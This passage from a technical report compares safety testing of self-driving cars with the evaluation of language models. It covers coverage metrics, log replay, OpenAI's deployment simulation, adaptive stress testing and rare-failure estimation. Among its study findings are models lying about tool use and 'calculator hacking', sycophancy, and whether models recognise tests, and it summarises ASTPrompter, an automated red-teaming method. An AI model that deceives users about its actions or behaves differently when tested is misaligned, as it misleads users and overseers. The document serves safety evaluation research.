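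Some researchers instead collect driving data until the number of distinct manoeuvre sequences stops rising. Nobody knows in advance where that number will level off, as de Gelder and colleagues note in their 2025 review. The Good–Turing rule doesn't require knowing the total, so it is useful for a list that may never be complete.

However, engineers can get almost any estimate by changing what counts as a type. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa on the road could be three types, each seen once, but grouping them as "object on the road" removes those single sightings and lowers the estimate. The rule also assumes that the next event comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, which stops being true when the fleet enters a new city. A single parade can put 40 costumed pedestrians in the log and make them look common. The 1.2% also estimates only how often unlisted events occur, so it doesn't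 show whether they are all minor, such as odd-looking trailers, or include something as dangerous as a missing bridge.

Broader entries make omissions less likely. DGITM (2025), a directorate of France's transport ministry, favours finite lists at the level of functional scenarios. It also wants the lists to cover more than collisions between two vehicles, including a variety of vulnerable road users and crowded scenes. This is probably the right way to start a list, but broad entries are easy to mark as covered too soon. A developer could mark "pedestrian near the car" as covered after testing someone at a crossing, without testing a person who jumps from a double-parked delivery truck.

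### What UN Regulation 185 requires

UN Regulation 185, which takes effect in January 2027, makes coverage part of a vehicle's approval. The manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*). The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations, system failures and cases in which the car must start a fallback.

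Assessors then check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (virtual, track and real-world testing) supports the manufacturer's safety claims. A manufacturer that can't safely stage a high-speed collision on a track could presumably simulate it instead, if it can justify the substitution. The regulation also allows coverage to be measured by both the scenarios tested and the driving skills the car demonstrates in them. Measuring skills matters because a scenario can run without testing the skill it was written for. For example, if the car is already stopping for a red light when another vehicle cuts in, the test shows little about how it handles cut-ins.

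None of the provisions that Foretellix quotes sets a numerical target. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, summarizes them by claiming that miles driven are not evidence. That goes further than the quoted text, which includes real-world testing as one of the three pillars. The word "reasonable" leaves much of the decision to the assessor. A manufacturer could choose attribute coverage as its metric and 100% as its target, and reach it with the four tests in the example above. The assessor would then have to object that the metric was too weak.

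Proposed guidance would help with that. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes judging coverage by four things together: the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario, and compliance with road rules. According to a footnote, none of the four is enough alone. Another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests, including some at or beyond the edge of the ODD. This is a useful check on a bad list because the assessors didn't write it.

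The guidance on sample sizes has become less specific. In a separate proposal, the European Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. The guidance may also come after the regulation. In September 2026, the UN's working group scheduled it for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

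### A denominator for a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that aren't. Any usable measure of the fraction tested therefore has to count units much coarser than individual prompts.

Requirement coverage carries over fairly directly if the developer has a behaviour document like OpenAI's Model Spec. It would have helped OpenAI before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, acknowledges that no specific evaluation tracked sycophancy, so a table of requirements and tests would have shown the missing test. Requirement coverage would still not reveal a harmful behaviour that the document doesn't mention.

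Combinatorial coverage also works up to a point. A developer could describe requests by ten attributes, such as language, subject, length of conversation and available tools, and cover all 720 pairs of values with only about 30 tests. These might show, for example, that a model handles refunds well in English but not in Thai. One test per pair is weaker evidence than it would be for a car, because models are sensitive to wording and can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

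Researchers have also tried to measure how much of the network itself has been tested. In ordinary software, developers measure the share of the code that their tests run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, which performs much the same calculations for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the network's basic units) that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Their software altered images to activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including some by networks trained to steer cars.

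Neuron coverage looked promising because it was a percentage and needed no list of situations. But DeepXplore searched for disagreements as well as new activations, so its success was weak evidence for the metric. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the metric separately in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They found that increasing coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards certain outputs.

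Even if every neuron had one clear function, activating each one once would show only that the tests had used every function, and the network could still combine the results wrongly. A developer may learn from low neuron coverage that its tests never use part of the network, but high coverage is poor evidence of safety. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes a stricter measure, parameter coverage, for driving software with explicit rules. A scenario covers a parameter only if changing that parameter changes the result. That works for a planner with a few dozen settings, but a language model has billions of weights, and changing one slightly rarely has a visible effect.

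A risk taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm that AI might cause, is a more practical denominator. A developer can use one to show that it tested for every listed harm, and to notice when its tests all concern the same few. But the lists differ a great deal. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) merged the risks from 43 existing frameworks into 23 groups. The average framework included only 34% of those groups, and the most comprehensive about 70%, so a developer could test for everything in an average framework and still miss about two thirds of the known groups. Merging the frameworks helps, but the merged list still contains only risks that had already been published.

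Developers can measure test coverage against real usage, which doesn't depend on what experts imagine. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) uses a language model to summarise conversations, then groups similar ones into clusters. Anthropic applied it to a million conversations with Claude. A developer could then report that it has at least 50 tests for each of the clusters that together make up, say, 95% of conversations. This would be good evidence about everyday reliability. The measure resembles the coverage of recorded driving and shares its weakness, because a broad enough cluster, such as "help with writing", can include almost anything.

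Developers can also apply the Good–Turing rule to usage data. Suppose a million conversations contain 3,000 types of request that occur exactly once. The chance that the next conversation is of a new type is then about 0.3%, so a service with 100 million conversations a day should expect about 300,000 such conversations daily. But *Clio*'s method assigns every conversation to the nearest cluster, however poor the fit, and drops small clusters to protect privacy. Both steps remove the one-time requests that the estimate is based on. A developer would have to count them separately, before discarding the small clusters.

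Even a careful count describes how people used the previous model. If a new model can finish tasks that the old one couldn't, users will make requests that don't appear in the old records. The estimate also gives every conversation the same weight, however much harm it could cause. Coverage would be 99.7% whether the 300,000 unlisted conversations were all requests for unusual kinds of poem or one of them produced a working plan for an attack.

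## Simulation and replay of recorded traffic

Developers can use records of past use to find situations missing from a test set, and they can also run new software on those records to see what it would have done. The car industry calls the second use log replay. It lets engineers try a release candidate on ordinary traffic without putting anyone at risk, but the people in the recording were responding to how the car drove at the time, even where the new software would have driven differently.

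### Replaying a drive

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, set out how Waymo simulates what its cars would have done if a safety driver hadn't taken over. They applied the procedure to 6.1 million miles that the cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers aboard. It has four steps:

1. Take the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor data.
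2. Run the driving software from that point and calculate the path it would have taken.
3. Check whether that path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
4. If it does, replace that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve, and check again for contact.

Engineers can run a newer software version through the same steps to compare it with the old one. For its published results, though, Waymo used the version that was driving at each takeover. Its engineers had used these takeovers to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events would have given misleadingly good results.

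More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated collisions, compared with 18 real ones in the same data, which also included 65,000 driverless miles. In 14 of the real collisions, someone ran into the back of the Waymo car. The vehicles met at an angle in 14 of the simulated collisions, often because one turned across the other's path, but in only one of the real ones. Safety drivers could apparently prevent most angled collisions but could do little about being hit from behind, so the real collisions alone would have given a poor picture of how the software drove.

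### When the recording stops being valid

The fourth step is necessary because the other people in a recording were reacting to what the car actually did. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the recording, the safety driver held that speed, but the software would have braked gently for a pedestrian, at 2 m/s². A real driver behind would have slowed down in response, but the replayed car continues at its recorded speed. After t seconds, the gap has shrunk by ½ × 2 × t², or t² metres, so the replayed car reaches the one in front after about 4.5 seconds and drives through it.

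Replay can also hide a failure. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed in the recording because the car had already begun to turn. The new software hesitates and turns two seconds later. The replayed driver slows anyway, leaving a gap that might not have existed on a real road, and the software passes the test. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this error false confidence and the opposite error a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is worse because it can put a dangerous release on the road.

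*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) uses the term "pose divergence" for the difference between the car's recorded and simulated behaviour. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, tested what happens when this difference is large. They took 2,636 recorded situations and gave the car a different but feasible path, such as another turn, a shifted lane position or a change of speed. When everyone else was replayed from the recording, the car collided in 83% of the situations. The figure would be much lower for ordinary driving, because they had picked situations in which other drivers would need to react, though those are also the situations in which a safety test is most useful.

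### Road users that react

The simplest fix is to control the other vehicles with a formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a simulator in which vehicles start with their recorded position and speed, then adjust their speed to the traffic around them. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. They therefore do not react to the car being tested, even though a collision would hurt them most.

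Newer simulators use neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues selected conflicts that reasonable driving could avoid and counted how many surrounding vehicles hit the test car and were at fault. The average fell from 0.98 per situation with plain replay to 0.14 with the best networks, which is still about one such collision in every seven situations.

Realism scores were a poor guide to this ability. In the usual realism test, the network controls every vehicle, including the one representing the test car, so it can coordinate them all. One network, CATK, had about 0.01 collisions with the test car per situation there. The figure rose to 0.14 when the test car followed a path the network didn't control.

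### Generated worlds

Recorded camera images also no longer match what the car would see if it takes a different path, because they show the view from the original one. Engineers can build a three-dimensional reconstruction from the recording and render new views, but these become inaccurate if the new path is too far from the original.

A world model is a neural network that generates what happens next in response to the car's actions. It can fill in what the cameras did not record. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. It can also convert a dashcam video into a simulated drive. Because Genie 3 learned from a very broad collection of videos, the model can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a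 tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

One of Waymo's examples is a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo had simulated anything like the flooded road behind its April recall. Generating a flood helps only if someone chooses the right flood to simulate, the simulated water produces realistic sensor readings, and the test has a sensible pass criterion.

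Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a world model needs its own validation before its results count as evidence. Engineers can check a conventional simulator's parts against physics, but a generated future has no recording to compare it with. The training data is also mostly normal driving. The model has seen few examples of what follows a bizarre manoeuvre, which is just what faulty software might attempt. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels:

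- L0: the generated world looks plausible.
- L1: different actions by the car lead to suitably different outcomes.
- L2: the developer states the conditions and length of simulation for which the results are valid, and the simulator refuses to go beyond them.
- L3: engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the driving software.
- L4: within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results on the road.

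They tried parts of the first three levels on two driving world models. The one with better image quality was worse at following the car's commands. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that good image quality can't replace tests at the higher levels.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all derive from one foundation model. An improvement to that model can benefit all three, but a mistake in it could also affect all three. If the model confused deep water with a wet road, the car might drive in, the simulator might show it passing through safely, and the Critic might not flag an error. Results from real roads would expose such an error, and Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace fully autonomous driving.

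### Checking a simulator against reality

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software in it and on a test track. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Volvo Cars validated its in-house simulator against track tests, using a representative subset of the scenarios it is meant for. The method synchronises the track runs, because two identical drives that started a moment apart would otherwise appear to differ throughout.

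An error in the simulated brakes can change the result of a test. In the earlier cut-in example, the system with the 0.3-second response needed a gap of 9.6 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the real car can brake at only 6 m/s², rather than the assumed 7.6 m/s², it needs 11.3 metres. The system would then pass the simulated test at any gap between 9.6 and 11.3 metres, even though the real car would crash.

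Few researchers check the whole chain from sensor data to crashes. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that simulated images closely resemble real ones without establishing that the car brakes at the same moment in simulation as in reality.

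The official frameworks have a similar gap. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five approaches to assessing simulators because they rely largely on self-reported information, which is a particular weakness if an outside supplier provides the model. These approaches also assess models one at a time, although a simulator usually combines several, and small errors in each could add up.

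### OpenAI's replay of conversations

The closest AI counterpart to log replay is a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. The company announced it in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how it works:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
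2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for the graders, which are also language models, and use them to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, with identifying details removed. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on the models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively and registered their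 forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance.

The team first registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set, which the researchers couldn't have adjusted to fit the results, but which OpenAI didn't have when it decided to release the model.

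### How accurate the forecasts were

When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

The simulation's 92% and the older tests' 54% represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13 cases, all involving disallowed content. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on their extremism prompts, so the older tests predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older tests in 7 of 10. It is a real weakness that the older tests can no longer distinguish between models on extremism, but the simulation's advantage on the other topics is much smaller than the overall percentages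 suggest.

The simulation also forecasts actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table gives five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
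| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows how useful the method can be, since it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, OpenAI would have made better predictions by assuming no change. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The data therefore didn't support the study's main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would predict better than assuming no change.

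Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Categories with changes that large are the important ones for a release decision, but nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

The method's best find was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it were searching the web. No one was tracking this before the release, but the automatic search found it when the researchers later simulated the release with older conversations. The misbehaviour came from the new model's replies, so replay can reveal failures that aren't in the log. The method's worst miss was also on calculator hacking, where the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

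To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Any difference from its real rates then had to come from the simulation, not the choice of conversations. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. The researchers suspect that these errors arose because the software that generated the test replies differed from the software that serves users. OpenAI has since fixed this difference. Without such differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Car developers can do the same check by replaying a drive with the same software that drove the car.

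OpenAI estimates that the method can measure behaviours as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Importance sampling, which samples risky conversations more often and corrects for this afterwards, could make it possible to measure rarer behaviours.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. This is too imprecise for a release decision, but an outside auditor could use it to notice a large problem.

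### Does the model notice?

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than most evaluations are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

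In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations with users. In an actual forecast, the release candidate continues conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that they don't sound like its own. The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of this mismatch.

### Where the two kinds of replay fail

OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply, so nobody has to model how the user would respond. This avoids the problem of the replayed car that drives through the car ahead, but it misses failures that build up over a conversation. For example, a candidate model might encourage a user's delusions a little more with each reply. If the older model gently disagreed for 20 messages in the recorded conversation, the candidate starts from a much safer point than it would have reached by itself.

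The effect of these older histories seems to have been modest for GPT-5.4. The factor of 2.5 comes from comparing GPT-5.4's replies in conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 to its replies in its own conversations. This is reassuring for two similar versions of one product, but a model with a very different manner could lead users to say different things. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

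Replay has the same problem for AI agents as for self-driving cars, because an agent's actions change what it sees next. If the old agent ran a test before editing a file and the new one edits the file first, the recorded test result may no longer apply. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools in a trial with 120,000 recorded sessions of its employees using a coding agent.

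At first the imitation was poor. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The third model's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

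On the scale by Oefinger and colleagues, this is mainly evidence for L0, because it shows that the sessions look real. Better evidence comes from a second check, in which GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones. Coding agents also have an advantage over cars here, because an engineer can run the new agent's commands on an exact copy of a codebase but can't copy a street with the people in it. That advantage disappears when the agent sends an email that a person has to answer.

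Both kinds of log record only past use. The WildChat result suggests that ordinary chat changes slowly enough for old conversations to remain somewhat informative. It is much weaker evidence about how people will use new abilities, because people rarely ask for things they know a model can't do. An AI company can't record what people will ask of a more capable model until some of them have it, whereas a car company can record a new city's traffic with safety drivers before it offers rides there.

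## Finding and estimating rare failures

Replayed conversations and simulated traffic both tend to miss very rare failures, because even a large sample may not contain one. Engineers can find such failures much sooner by choosing difficult conditions for each test. But the share of tests that fail then doesn't match the failure rate in normal use, so the choice of method depends on whether the engineers want to find failures or estimate how often they happen.

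Engineers may simply want an example of a failure, but these are often too easy to find. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment, so a search for any collision may return one that nobody could have avoided. The most likely failure is usually more useful, because fixing it improves safety more. For a release decision, though, engineers need to know how often failures occur, which means adding up the probabilities of every way the system can fail, including ways nobody has seen.

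### What plain sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run N random trials and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the count will be about pN, give or take √(pN). The relative error is therefore about

1 / √(pN).

Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the probability is one in a million, that means 100 million trials. At ten seconds per simulation, this is about 32 years of simulated driving, and each new software version needs its own trials. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion trials for a probability of one in a billion. Setting an upper limit on the failure rate takes fewer trials than estimating it, and is possible even when no failures occur, as with road miles.

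### Searching for the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm plays against the system inside a simulator. It controls the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or the errors in a sensor reading, and tries to make the system fail. A probability model supplies p(x | s), the likelihood of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. The algorithm's reward has three parts:

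- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses d, a measure of how far the system was from failing, such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the most likely path to failure earns the highest total reward. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a crash with three slightly unusual moves, each with a probability of 0.1, or with one bizarre leap with a probability of one in a million. The three moves reduce the reward by 6.9 in total and the leap reduces it by 13.8, so the algorithm chooses the three moves. The penalty d guides the search before it has found any failure.

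Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They had the software only in compiled form, but the method doesn't need access to a system's inner workings if it can control the simulator's random numbers. They also describe a variant that runs two systems in parallel and looks for the most likely situation in which one fails and the other doesn't. This variant is well suited to testing software updates. For example, before its August 2025 release, Waymo could have used such a search to look for school bus encounters in which the old version waited and the new one drove on.

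Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car approaching a crosswalk in three set-ups with one or two pedestrians, and the search found a collision in each. In two of them, the pedestrian had turned towards the car and was to blame. The other exposed a defect in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The researchers counted every collision as a failure. They suggest counting only those for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of responsibility.

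They also compared two search algorithms, and report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. Their figures support this for two set-ups, but in the one with the real defect the share was 43%. These shares were calculated after multiplying the tree search counts by 100 to allow for repeated runs. In the set-up with the defect, a single tree search found a collision in about 18,500 steps on average, compared with 800,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did find likelier collisions in all three set-ups, but the researchers chose the pedestrians' probability distributions by hand, so "likelier" depends on their guess about how people walk.

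Even a perfect search for the most likely failure doesn't give the failure rate. A car's most likely path to a crash might have a probability of one in 100 million. If there are 10,000 other paths, each half as likely, the chance of a crash is about one in 20,000.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate by making failures more common in the tests and correcting for this afterwards. Engineers draw situations from a proposal distribution q, which contains more dangerous situations than the real distribution p. They then weight each failure by how much rarer its situation is in reality:

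estimated rate = (1/N) × sum over all failures of p(x) / q(x).

Suppose the other car brakes hard in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is then one in a million cut-ins. Engineers run 20,000 simulations and make the other car brake hard in half of them. They should see about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is one in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match it.

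Now suppose the car also crashes in two of every million ordinary cut-ins because it misjudges a rare type of trailer, which raises the true rate to about three in a million. The 10,000 simulations without hard braking have only a 2% chance of including such a crash. In the other 98% of cases, the engineers still get an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. If a trailer crash does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 100 in a million. The method is still correct on average, but the actual relative error is about 470%. If the proposal leaves out the trailer, more runs will not correct the estimate.

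Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates these two problems. If r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail, the squared relative error is

(1 − r + D) / (rN),

where D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways of failing. In the first example r is 0.005 and D is zero. The trailer barely changes r but raises D to more than 2,000. Engineers can measure r by counting failures, but they can't measure D reliably, because the failures that contribute most to it are the ones missing from the sample.

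The best-known driving result of this kind is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. Most moments in ordinary driving don't affect safety, so they removed those from the training data and trained only on the critical ones. They based the traffic on recordings of real driving and used importance weights to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic, so an estimate that needs 100 million ordinary trials would need between 1,000 and 100,000 with this method.

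### Likely failures in language models

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models. It trains one model to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that lead a second model to produce unsafe text. The reward combines the likelihood of the attacking text with an unsafety score from Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content. Including likelihood discourages the near-gibberish that earlier automated attacks often produced, which is easy to filter out and unlikely to come up in normal use.

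The table gives the results against Llama 3.1 8B. Log perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, so lower values mean more likely text.

| Source of the attacking text | Average log perplexity | Replies that Llama Guard considered unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 4.42 | 5.7% |
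| Human-written attacks | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untuned model | 3.07 | 2.6% |

Hardy and colleagues report two improvements for ASTPrompter, each against a different baseline. Its success rate was about five times higher than the fine-tuned model's, though the fine-tuned model's text was slightly more likely. Its text was 2.1 times as likely as that of AdvPrompter, which did worse on both measures. Hardy and colleagues also describe the attacking text as nearly as likely as the untuned model's. But the difference of 0.6 in log-likelihood applies to every token, so a 20-token message is roughly 160,000 times less likely.

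The tested models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and no safety training after pretraining, and each result comes from a single training run. Hardy and colleagues used Llama Guard both to train the attacker and to score it, so some of the successes may exploit that classifier's mistakes. They also use "likely" in an unusual sense, to mean how likely the tested model would be to write the attacking text itself. This measure helps find conversations that could drift into harm without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often users would type such text.

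### Estimating very small probabilities

To test an estimator, researchers need to know the true probability of failure, so most of this work has used small models and artificial failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a failure as a particular token becoming the model's top choice after a random string of text. The models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

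Two of the estimators use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of the model's internal activations into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent and recombines them, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The baseline is the best possible constant guess.

On the four-layer model, the average loss was 2.62 for the constant guess, 2.16 for the decomposition and 1.48 for the better importance sampling method. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 to one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. The improvement is modest, and Wu and Hilton measured it after adjusting every method's outputs using the true probabilities. They also drew each input token independently, so the inputs were very unlike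 real text.

They remain interested in methods based on activations because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. For some systems, finding one is practically impossible even though the probability is easy to work out. For example, the output of a good cryptographic hash function looks random, so anyone can calculate the chance of a particular value, but nobody can find an input that produces it.

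Iterative unalignment, a method by Yang and colleagues, estimates how often a model's own randomness leads to a failure on a fixed prompt. The proposal is a copy of the model with its parameters altered to make the failure more common. Both models assign an exact probability to every output, so the correction is easy to calculate. But small differences multiply over a long output. If the original gives each of 50 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the copy does, the correction for the whole output is about 117. The training therefore penalises the copy for departing from the original, and adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the corrections have become across outputs.

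Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion. When the event was a chosen token appearing, with a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. They report that an earlier method, which steers a model's activations, had improved efficiency by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000.

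With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in 10 million from one in 10 billion, but not to measure a 10% improvement. Most of the events were single tokens, because the researchers could calculate their true probabilities from the model's predictions. None involved an agent using tools. For an agent that might delete a database, the researchers suggest training the copy to issue delete commands more often, since every such failure includes one. The copy could still miss some ways of reaching the command, and the weights the developer sees might not show the omission.

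### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a proposal distribution. The method generates many responses at once, pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. It copies responses from the likelier groups, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

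Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and four of them look likely to turn toxic. The method might replace those four with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.04, and keep 50 of the other 96, which share the remaining 0.96. If 10 of the 50 copies turn toxic and none of the other responses do, the estimated probability is 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%. Grouping the responses badly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

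The best version was only 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling when tested on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, with a toxic outcome that occurred about once in 80,000 responses. That version grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a toxicity score. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. Even for the best version, the spread between runs was about one and a half times the estimate.

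Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. But the failures they report for that model had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough to measure by plain sampling with at most a few tens of thousands of responses.

The method's main advantage is that a developer can reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes. This is useful because companies often revise their definitions of harmful content. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the responses, which made failures 6.6 times as common. Two methods with learned proposals had estimated the original rate to within 8%, but their estimates of the new rate were about 60% too low because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic responses and undersampled the milder ones that now counted as failures. Three of the four versions of the weighted ensemble estimated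 the new rate to within about 2%, and the other was within 15%.

### Choosing between estimators

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited Wu and Hilton's test and found that the best estimator depends on how the scoring treats mistakes. The importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had to adjust the estimates using the true values, which a developer wouldn't have in real use.

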